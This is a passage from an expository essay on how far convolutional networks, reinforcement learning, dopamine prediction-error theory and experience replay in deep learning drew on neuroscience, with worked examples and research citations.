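| One hidden layer, fully connected | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Two hidden layers, local connections | 1,226 | 88.5% |
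| The same, with shared weights in the first | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| The same, with shared weights in both | 1,060 | 98.4% |

All the networks classified every training image correctly. On the test images, local connections alone improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or two or three images, while weight sharing, which has a weaker basis in biology, improved it by about ten points. The test was small and rather easy, because all 480 images were shifted copies of 120 drawings, and a random split would have put copies of the same drawing in both the training and test sets.

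Neuroscientists know of no mechanism by which cells in the cortex could share weights. Sharing would require that when one synapse changes, the corresponding synapses on cells that respond to other parts of the scene change by the same amount. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses did this, but he pointed to experiments on fish and amphibians. After surgeons removed half of the tectum, a brain area that receives signals from the eye, the nerve fibres from the whole retina grew back into the remaining half in the right order. In Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*, he recalled that this regrowth had inspired him to let one "seed cell" pass its connections to the others.

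The 1980 paper also cites this research, so the recollection is believable. But the regrowth shows only that fibres can keep their order, not that distant cells copy the strength of one another's synapses. The cortex may reach a similar result without copying. Edges at every angle eventually cross every part of the retina, so cells in different places could learn similar filters separately. That would take far more experience than learning one filter for all of them.

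Fukushima turned Hubel and Wiesel's findings into a convolutional network, and the biology reached LeCun and colleagues mostly through his work. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, by Zador, Fellous and colleagues, gives the usual version of the story, in which Fukushima and later LeCun both "translated" the findings into such networks. But LeCun and colleagues cited no study of the brain in their digit paper. They justified local features by their known advantages in recognising shapes, and shared weights by the argument that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others. They did call the design "reminiscent of the Neocognitron", Fukushima's network, and LeCun later traced its two kinds of layer to simple and complex cells.

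### AlexNet, part by part

Convolutional networks were later used to read cheques, but most computer vision researchers ignored them until 2012. That year a much larger one won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program was counted as wrong on a photograph if the correct category was not among its five best guesses. According to the summary *AlexNet*, the winner was wrong 15.3% of the time and the runner-up 26.2%.

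*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, 2012) described the winning network, now called AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters, over 20,000 times as many as the digit reader. Besides its size, people usually mention three features, and each has at some point been given a biological explanation.

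Rectified units output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their output can take any positive value, so Etter's description of the activation functions deep learning took from the brain as "all-or-none" fits McCulloch and Pitts's neurons but not rectified units. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio had made a better biological case in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), arguing that cortical neurons rarely fire at their maximum rate and that most are silent at any moment, both of which suit a rectifier. Fukushima's cells were rectified as early as 1980 because their outputs stood for firing rates, which can't be negative.

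Krizhevsky used rectified units for a different reason, which was to speed up training. Earlier networks commonly used tanh, a function that flattens out for large totals. At a total of 3 its slope is about 0.01, so backpropagation passes back only about a hundredth of the error. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for every positive total. In a test on small images, a network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh.

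Response normalisation is the one feature for which the AlexNet paper itself gave a biological motive, comparing it to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. It divides each unit's output by

(2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

where S is the sum of the squared outputs at the same position in five neighbouring feature maps, including the unit's own. If they are all nearly silent, the divisor is about 1.7. If S is 20,000, it rises to 2.8, so a unit counts for less when others are also very active. The neocognitron had contained a similar division. In AlexNet it reduced the error by a little over one percentage point. But Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, trained one of their networks with and without it. The error on the first guess was 29.7% with it and 29.6% without, so they left it out of their deeper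 networks, and most later designs dropped it too.

Dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer each time the network processes a training example. The AlexNet paper justified it as a substitute for training many networks and averaging their predictions, which would take more computation. It also stops a unit from relying on particular other units, which reduces overfitting, the tendency to memorise training examples instead of learning what they have in common.

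Two papers on dropout compare the method to biology. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) ended *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* by noting a similarity to a theory of sexual reproduction, in which sex keeps breaking up sets of genes and so favours genes that work well with many different other genes. Two years later, the same group presented the comparison as the reason for the method, in a section called "Motivation" near the beginning of a longer paper, *Dropout*.

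Even if it was the reason, it came from evolutionary theory, not neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2017 that the randomness of neural firing had motivated dropout, and cited the 2012 paper. Hinton gave another explanation in an online question session in 2014. He had noticed that the tellers at his bank kept changing, and supposed that this made it harder for them to conspire against the bank. Dropout looks more like a good statistical idea that people explained with analogies than an idea taken from the brain.

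### Networks as models of the visual cortex

During training, many of AlexNet's first-layer filters became detectors for lines at particular angles, like simple cells, although nobody had programmed them to detect edges. This convergence was not fully independent, because the network's layout was already partly inspired by the cortex. The similarity encouraged neuroscientists to ask whether the deeper layers also resembled parts of the brain.

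Yamins, Hong and colleagues tested this with James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They showed monkeys thousands of images of objects against varied backgrounds while recording from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They gave the same images to a convolutional network trained only to name objects. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of the outputs of the network's units to the site's responses to some of the images, then used it to predict the responses to the rest.

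The network's top layer predicted about half of the explainable variance in the neurons' responses, which is the part that recurs when the monkey sees the same image again. This was far better than earlier models had done. The network's middle layers best predicted responses in V4, an earlier visual area. Across many candidate networks, those that named objects more accurately also predicted the neurons better. Neuroscientists had spent decades trying to design such models by hand, but this network did better after being trained on a task and fitted to neurons only in the last step.

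In 2018, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues turned this method into a public ranking with *Brain-Score*, which rates networks on how well they predict neural recordings and how closely their mistakes match people's. They found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to have higher scores, but that this relationship weakened above about 70% accuracy.

A high score does not show that a network works like the brain. Suppose one system recognises animals by their outlines and another by their fur. On ordinary photographs, each would predict the other well, because animal outlines and fur nearly always appear together. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* and argue that researchers should test specific hypotheses with images designed to tell them apart. They add that networks explain few of the findings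 from psychologists' experiments of this kind.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) had run one such test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made pictures in which the shape and the texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard convolutional network did so only 22% of the time. Scaling up models has since closed most of this gap. A vision model with 22 billion parameters that Google described in 2023 chose the shape 87% of the time.

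Recent studies disagree about whether larger networks are becoming more like the brain. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. As the networks grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their ability to predict neural responses levelled off. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that the most accurate networks had stopped improving as models of primate vision and were getting worse on some measures. But in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) compared versions of one model with human brain recordings and found that more training, larger size and more natural images each increased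 the similarity.

These studies used different networks, species and measures, so they may not contradict one another directly. They do rule out the hope, held in 2014, that making a network better at recognition would automatically make it a better model of the cortex.

A network's success at predicting brain activity is also little evidence that the brain shares its wiring, because networks with very different wiring can predict that activity about equally well. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Convolutional networks did about as well as transformers, which have a very different architecture. The images used for training made more difference than the choice between these two architectures.

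### Vision without convolution

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention can pass information between any two patches, however far apart. The network has no small receptive fields that gradually widen and no pooling between layers, and it has to learn which patches are next to each other.

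Vision transformers keep little of Hubel and Wiesel's scheme. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, they were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but after training on 300 million images they were slightly more accurate. The cortical layout had given convolutional networks useful assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels belong together, but a network could learn these from enough examples.

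Vision transformers kept weight sharing, since they process every patch with the same weights. They kept it more completely than any other part of the convolutional network, although no one has found weight sharing in the cortex.

The Swin transformer of 2021 restored local processing and a hierarchy by limiting attention to small windows and merging patches from layer to layer. Convolution has also performed better than its critics expected. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, found that convolutional networks trained on about four billion images matched vision transformers given a similar amount of computing. Most of the largest vision models are now transformers, partly because the same architecture can handle text and images together. Engineers still use convolution where data or computing power is scarce, as in medical imaging and on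 phones, and many image generators use a convolutional network to compress images and to restore them at the end.

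## Did reinforcement learning come from the study of animals and dopamine?

Convolutional networks learn from labelled images, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a reward, a number that measures how well the learner did without specifying what it should have done. The idea came from experiments on animal behaviour, and much of the mathematics came from engineering. Neuroscientists discovered only in the 1990s that some brain cells seem to signal the same error used in a reinforcement learning algorithm that was by then more than ten years old.

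The experiments that inspired the reinforcement learning algorithm measured animals' behavior rather than their neural activity. Hassabis and colleagues are right to trace reinforcement learning to neuroscience under their definition, which includes psychology.

### Puzzle boxes and blocking

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by an action such as clawing at a string. At first a cat scratched and bit at everything until it found the right action by accident. Over repeated trials its escape time might fall from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike's "Law of Effect" states that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in the same situation if satisfaction followed it, and less likely if discomfort did.

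Early computer scientists knew this idea. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system" that made random choices, kept them after a pleasure signal and cancelled them after a pain signal. Marvin Minsky built a machine that learned from reinforcement, with parts meant to resemble synapses. But most researchers then turned to learning from correct answers, including Rosenblatt and Widrow, although they used the language of reward and punishment.

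Ivan Pavlov studied a different kind of learning, in which food arrives regardless of what the animal does and the animal learns what predicts it. A dog that has often heard a metronome before being fed salivates at the sound. Pavlov's laboratory showed such a dog a black square followed by the metronome, without food. After ten pairings the dog salivated at the square, although food had never followed it. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning.

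In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin showed that animals do not always learn to connect two things that occur together. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time. The usual explanation for this effect, called blocking, is that the light already predicts the food, so the food is no surprise.

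Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this explanation into a rule in 1972:

ΔV = α(R − ΣV)

V is how strongly a cue predicts the reward, R is the size of the reward, ΣV is the total prediction of all the cues present, and α is the learning rate. Suppose R is 1 and α is 0.25. If a rat gets the light and sound together from the start, V for each rises by 0.25 on the first trial and 0.125 on the second, and both settle at 0.5. If V for the light is already 1 when the sound is added, the error is 0 and the sound gains nothing. Rescorla and Wagner had arrived at essentially the Widrow-Hoff rule, which engineers had published 12 years earlier.

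The rule treats a whole trial as a single moment, so it can't explain Pavlov's black square. When the square and the metronome appear without food, R is 0 but the metronome predicts 1, so the error is −1. The rule therefore makes the square a sign that no food is coming.

### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

In 1972 the physiologist Harry Klopf complained that learning research had neglected what animals want. He proposed that each neuron individually seeks pleasure, treating excitation as reward and inhibition as punishment. When a neuron fires, the synapses that helped to fire it briefly become "eligible" for change. They strengthen if more excitation follows and weaken if inhibition follows, which in effect extends Hebb's postulate to include the consequences of firing.

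Like Hebb, Klopf was guessing. He was probably wrong that reward reaches a neuron through its ordinary inputs, since neuromodulators such as dopamine now look like better candidates for carrying it. But he seems to have been right about eligibility. In 2014 researchers found that some synapses in the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions, become lastingly stronger only if dopamine arrives within seconds of the two connected cells firing.

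Klopf's ideas led Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, at the University of Massachusetts, to concentrate on learning from reward. Sutton had studied psychology, and in 1978 he began connecting Klopf's proposal to experiments on conditioning. By 1981 he and Barto had a model that accounted for the black square.

### The temporal-difference error

Sutton and Barto let an animal learn from a change in its expectations as well as from a reward. In the modern version, each situation, or state, has a value V, which is the total reward the learner expects from then on. At every step, the learner computes the temporal-difference error:

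δ = reward + γV(next) − V(now)

It then adds αδ to V(now). The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If Pavlov's metronome has a value of 1, the square has a value of 0, and γ is 1, the error in going from the square to the metronome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the square gains value without any food. If the food never returns, the metronome loses its value and the square eventually does too, as happens in animals.

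Now suppose cue A always comes before cue B, and B always comes before a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), and all values start at 0. Cue A comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error when A appears | Error when B appears | Error at the reward | V(A) afterwards | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
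| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first trial, the reward is the only surprise. By the third trial, B has a value of 0.875 and A has a value of 0.5, and part of the error has moved to the cues. Eventually the whole error occurs when A appears, because A is the only event the learner can't predict. If the reward then doesn't come, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

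The model also predicted, before anyone had tested it, that blocking would fail if the new cue started earlier than the old one, and that the old cue would then lose some of its strength. In 1987 the psychologist E. James Kehoe and two colleagues confirmed this in rabbits. Temporal-difference learning was therefore a successful theory of animal behaviour before anyone compared it with neurons.

### What engineering contributed

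In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman was working on optimal control, the problem of finding the best way to steer a system over time. He defined the value of a state by the values of the states that can follow it:

V(now) = max [reward + γV(next)]

The maximum is over the available actions, and if chance affects the outcome, the quantity in brackets is an average. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, typically works backwards from the end, much as Kelley and Bryson did with flight paths. It needs a complete description of what every action leads to, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

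For a learner whose way of acting is fixed, Bellman's equation holds without the maximum. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the equation's two sides, measured on one step of experience. A learner that keeps reducing this gap is solving the equation by trial and error, without a complete description of its environment.

Chris Watkins united the two traditions in 1989 with Q-learning, which learns a value Q for each action in each state. Its error is the reward plus γ times the highest Q available in the next state, minus the Q of the action just taken. By then the field could be described in terms of control as well as conditioning. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a simple, direct method for the adaptive optimal control of nonlinear systems.

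Engineers arrived at temporal-difference learning without studying animals. In 1959 Arthur Samuel's draughts program adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of later positions. Samuel didn't mention animal learning, and seems to have started from a suggestion by Claude Shannon about chess. Ian Witten published the simplest form of the temporal-difference rule in 1977, as part of a controller. Sutton and Barto recognised the connection to Samuel's work only later, and found Witten's paper in 1981 as they were finishing related work. Psychology's influence on them is well documented, but the method could probably have emerged without it.

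That related work was the actor-critic method, in which a critic learns the values and an actor chooses actions. The actor uses the critic's error to make those actions more or less likely in future. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used the method to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a failure signal as the only feedback.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used the temporal-difference error to train a neural network by backpropagation. The program played backgammon against itself until it could compete with the best human players. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the same approach gave disappointing results on other problems because learning often became unstable. That changed in 2013 with the Deep Q-Network, which learned to play Atari video games, partly thanks to experience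 replay.

### The dopamine recordings

Wolfram Schultz, a neurophysiologist at the University of Fribourg, was studying movement rather than looking for a learning algorithm. Parkinson's disease kills neurons that release dopamine, and patients have trouble starting movements, so he and Ranulfo Romo recorded from these neurons while monkeys reached for food in a covered bin. The neurons' activity had little to do with the movement. Many fired when the monkey's hand touched food, but not when it touched only the wire that usually held the food. In another task, the monkey saw and heard a bin open before reaching into it. After training, the neurons responded to the opening bin and no longer to the food.

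Schultz's group then taught monkeys to press a lever for juice when a light came on. Early in training, the neurons fired when the juice arrived; later, they fired when the light appeared. When the researchers added another light one second earlier to show which of two levers to press, the neurons fired at that light instead. If a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, the neurons fired less than normal at about the time the juice should have come, even though no external cue marked that moment.

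These responses follow the same pattern as the errors in the table. According to the British Neuroscience Association, Peter Dayan recognised the match while working at the Salk Institute in California. Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski published a model based on it in 1996. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the study had been rejected seven times. At least two other groups, one including Barto, published similar interpretations in the mid-1990s.

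Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the recordings with the equation. Since firing rates can't be negative, they assumed that a neuron's output is the error plus a steady background rate, so a drop below that rate represents a negative error. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded to rewards and cues. Unpleasant events, such as a puff of air on the hand, did not cause the same bursts.

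The idea moved from AI to neuroscience, because the algorithm came first and later explained the recordings. But the two were not fully independent, since data on how animals learn predictions had inspired the algorithm, as Schultz and colleagues point out. Some resemblance is therefore to be expected if dopamine drives that kind of learning. Still, a model that fits behaviour doesn't have to match any particular cells, and this one matched the activity of one type of neuron from moment to moment.

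The 1997 model had a weakness in how it kept time. To predict when the juice would arrive, it assumed that a light sets off a chain of internal signals, one for each time step and each with its own weight. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this. In the simplest version of the model, the chain also keeps running after early juice, which wrongly predicts a dip in firing at the usual juice time. When juice came half a second early, the actual neurons fired, but their firing did not dip at the usual time.

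In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine causes learning, which recordings alone couldn't show. They used rats whose dopamine neurons they could switch on with light. Rats normally learn little about a new cue when another cue already predicts the reward, an effect called blocking, because a fully predicted reward should produce no prediction error. When the researchers triggered a burst of dopamine activity at the moment of the reward, the rats did learn about the new cue. An artificial burst can therefore act as a positive prediction error, though this doesn't prove that natural bursts follow the temporal-difference formula.

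### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

AI researchers later changed the algorithm, and neuroscientists looked for the same change in the brain. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts the average future reward. Distributional reinforcement learning, which became popular around 2017, makes many predictions, some more optimistic than others, that together describe the range of possible rewards. It can at least double the performance of a deep learning system.

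The predictions differ because parts of the system vary in how much weight they give good surprises relative to bad ones. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal chances. A predictor that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles at 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight settles at 7.5, because three times a good surprise of 2.5 balances a bad surprise of 7.5. One with the opposite weights settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 would then produce errors of 0, −2.5 and +2.5, because it equals the first prediction, falls below the second and exceeds the third.

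Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in recordings from mice. In one task, a mouse received one of seven amounts of liquid, chosen at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each dopamine neuron, the researchers estimated the reversal point, the amount of liquid at which its response changed from a decrease in firing to an increase. If all the neurons signalled the same error, their reversal points would differ only because of noise.

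They differed far more than that. When the reward was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their background rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Reversal points estimated from a random half of the data predicted those from the other half, with a correlation of 0.58. Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also tended to have higher reversal points, as the theory requires.

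In the other task, each smell signaled to the mice a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic, responding to the 50% smell more as they did to the 90% smell, and 9 were significantly pessimistic, responding more as they did to the 10% smell. By chance, only about three would be expected to show either pattern.

The differences could have come from comparing different mice, since most had too few recorded neurons to analyse separately. But when the mouse with the most neurons in the first task received 5 microlitres, 6 of its 16 neurons fired above their background rate and 5 fired below it. The result applies only to the later part of the response, because the researchers left out the first 200 milliseconds after each reward, when the neurons responded positively to every amount.

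*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in decisions. The neurons also differed in how quickly they learned from good and bad surprises. This is a more direct test of how the predictions arise, because in the theory they result from unequal learning.

### Looking back for causes

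Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, rejected the prediction-error account of dopamine. They proposed that when an animal gets a reward, it looks back and learns which cues came before the reward more often than expected by chance. The animal can then calculate how well a cue predicts the reward by using Bayes' rule to convert the probability of the cue given the reward into the probability of the reward given the cue.

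The probability that a reward follows a tone (looking forward) can differ from the probability that a tone came before a reward (looking back). If a tone sounds 20 times and a reward follows each time, both probabilities are 100%. If the animal also gets 20 rewards without a tone, the first probability is still 100%, but the second falls to 50%.

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two theories made different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum) of mice. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The prediction-error theory predicted that the first drops would cause the largest response, because they were the least expected. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first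 drop, so they had not needed time to learn that they liked sugar. The response was also larger after a longer wait, while the prediction-error model predicted a smaller one.

In another test, a tone came three seconds before the sugar. The dopamine response to the tone had already peaked by the time the mice began licking in anticipation, which is hard to explain if the same error trains both the dopamine response and the licking. When the researchers stopped giving sugar, the mice stopped licking, but the tone still caused dopamine release long afterwards.

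Some of the other tests depend on which version of the prediction-error model is used. When Jeong and colleagues added sugar between trials, the response to the tone fell quickly. Their version of the model predicted no change, but it ignores the time between trials. The error at the tone is the tone's value minus the value of the moment before it. If the model also learns during the wait between trials, extra sugar raises the value of waiting, which reduces the error at the tone.

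In reply, Qian and colleagues ran an experiment that added rewards either without warning or after a different cue. Both kinds should weaken the backward link from reward to the original cue, but only unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable. Unannounced rewards had the stronger effect, which favours prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which sides with Jeong and colleagues, calls the design elegant but the conclusion premature. It argues that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as one, so rewards after either cue protect the link. That is possible, but it is an extra assumption, much like those that defenders of prediction errors make about time.

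Newer results have not settled the dispute. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, found that dopamine tracks how closely a particular cue and reward go together. Both theories can accommodate this in some form. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse rewarded every ten minutes learns ten times as much from each reward as one rewarded every minute, so after an hour they have learned equally well. A retrospective model explains this rule. A temporal-difference model could include it by changing the learning rate, but the original theory does not require it.

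Dopamine sometimes rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward. This is hard to explain with the simplest prediction-error model, since a fully expected reward should cause no error along the way. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that these ramps appeared only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trials themselves. By contrast, *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine reflects an animal's inferences about its situation, which fits a prediction error computed from beliefs about hidden causes as well as from the cues the animal can see.

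The simple model of 1997 is therefore wrong in some details, particularly about time. The broader idea that dopamine signals prediction errors may still be right, because a temporal-difference model's predictions can vary greatly depending on how researchers define its states. That flexibility helps the theory accommodate conflicting results, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Temporal-difference learning is useful in AI whether or not it describes dopamine correctly.

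### The Turing Award and language models

Barto and Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning. By the time the award was announced in March 2025, companies were using reinforcement learning to train the large language models behind chatbots.

A language model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then changes which answers it tends to give. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. This network's score for an answer is then used as the reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

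Thorndike's principle survives in both cases, since the model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. The idea of comparing the reward with an expectation survives too. In 2022, OpenAI still used an actor and a critic to train models on human preferences. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, dropped the critic when it trained its R1 model, released in January 2025. It had R1 produce several answers to each question and used their average reward as the expectation. If one of four answers is right, the average is 0.25, so the right answer scores 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. DeepSeek's method also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards. If all four are right, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from them, for much the same reason that Kamin's rats learned nothing about the sound.

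Without the critic, the model no longer learns each prediction from the next, the method Sutton and Barto used to explain second-order conditioning. Every word of a right answer gets the same credit, including any unhelpful detours. Minsky described this problem in 1961, when he asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it.

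## Did memory and attention in deep networks come from the brain?

Hassabis and colleagues argue that neuroscience continued to shape AI in the 2010s, citing attention, episodic memory (memory for particular events), working memory and continual learning. The engineers' original papers support this claim for a method of protecting old knowledge and for some networks with an external memory. They offer weak support for experience replay and almost none for the kind of attention that today's language models use.

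### Two speeds of learning

Experience replay means storing past experiences and training on them again later. It helped the Deep Q-Network learn Atari games, and Hassabis and colleagues write that it was "directly inspired" by the theory of complementary learning systems. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly set out that theory in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995) to explain a puzzle about amnesia.

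After an operation removed most of his hippocampus on both sides, a patient known as HM could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. He also lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, but older ones seemed intact. Animal experiments showed the same pattern. Rats lost a memory completely if their hippocampus was damaged within a day of the experience, but kept much of it if the damage came later. The hippocampus therefore seems to hold a memory only until the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, can manage without it. McClelland and colleagues asked why the neocortex doesn't store the memory at once.

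They found an answer in the failures of artificial networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had trained a network on word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then on a second list that paired the same first words with new partners, such as "locomotive–banana". People who learn two such lists can still recall more than half of the first. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got a single answer on the second list right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both lists use the same weights, and training on the second list changes those weights to fit only that list.

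McClelland and colleagues showed how a network can learn new facts with little damage to what it already knows. They took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly, but began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, the network learned them more slowly, but its earlier knowledge was hardly affected.

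In their theory, the brain learns both quickly and safely because it has two systems. The hippocampus stores an experience quickly, in a pattern that involves few cells and overlaps little with other patterns. During rest and sleep it reactivates the pattern, and each time the synapses in the neocortex change a little, so the neocortex learns new experiences mixed with old ones. Recordings supported part of this. Matthew Wilson and McNaughton had found in 1994 that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept afterwards. But McClelland and colleagues admitted there was little direct evidence that this activity reinstated patterns in the neocortex.

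The theory therefore came partly from AI. If the engineers of the Deep Q-Network took replay from it, they were using an idea that psychologists had developed by studying why artificial networks forget.

### Experience replay

The engineers had an older source. Three years before the theory appeared, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin introduced the term "experience replay" and tested the method in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992). Lin argued that ordinary reinforcement learning is wasteful because it uses each experience once and throws it away, although some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are expensive.

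Replay also spreads credit faster. Suppose a robot takes five steps along a corridor and finds a reward at the end. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, the robot learns from the first run only that the last position is valuable. It learns about the position before that on the second run, and needs five runs to learn that the start of the corridor is worth entering. If it replays the first run once in reverse order, the value passes back to the start.

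Lin tested replay in a simulated world of 25 by 25 squares, where a learner had to collect up to 15 pieces of food while four enemies chased it. Learners with replay improved much faster, but their final performance after 300 games was not clearly better than that of learners without it.

Lin (1993), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks*, added a second reason for replay, the "re-learning problem". A robot that explores one part of its world for a long time forgets what it learned about another part, and replay refreshes its memory. McClelland and colleagues proposed the same cure for this problem, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. A biological version of the idea was available, since Marr had suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus reinstates memories during sleep, but Lin's argument for replay is based on how networks behave and doesn't mention the brain.

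Lin's work looks more like convergence than borrowing. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson reported that when rats pause after a run, their hippocampal cells often replay the run in reverse, the order Lin had already recommended for spreading credit to earlier actions.

The first paper on the Deep Q-Network, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), credited replay to Lin and gave three reasons for using it, none of which came from biology. First, the network can learn from each experience many times. Second, successive moments of a game look alike, and drawing experiences at random breaks up these runs of similar experiences. Third, the network's current behavior determines what it experiences next. If it mostly moves left, it sees mostly the left side of the screen, which can trap it in bad behavior or make learning unstable. Replay counters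 this by averaging over the network's behavior at many earlier points in training.

Two years later, the group published a longer version in Nature, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Replay worked in essentially the same way, but the paper now called it "biologically inspired" and cited McClelland and colleagues and a review of replay in the hippocampus, alongside Lin. Google's blog post about the paper, *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), called replay "neurobiologically inspired". The authors added since the 2013 paper included Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, neuroscientists who had both studied the hippocampus.

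Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and he may well have encouraged colleagues to try replay because of what he knew about the hippocampus, but the 2013 paper doesn't mention any such influence. Lin had already described the mechanism and the reasons for it, so "directly inspired" is too strong.

The mechanism also resembles the brain's replay less than the public accounts suggest. The 2013 algorithm replays experiences during the game, after every move, although Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, compared the mechanism with an artificial agent that needs to sleep. The algorithm also draws separate moments at random from the last million frames, whereas the hippocampus replays events in sequence.

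Whatever its origin, replay mattered a great deal to this network. For the Nature paper, the group trained versions with and without it and reported these scores:

| Game | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 10.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 141.9 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 2,867.7 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 1,003.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 373.2 |

This comparison removes replay without replacing it. In 2016, Mnih and another group of colleagues replaced it by running many copies of the game at once, so that the network learned from different situations at the same time. Like replay, this made successive experiences less similar, and the new system outperformed the earlier ones in half the training time. Replaying memories was therefore only one way to give the network the varied experience it needed.

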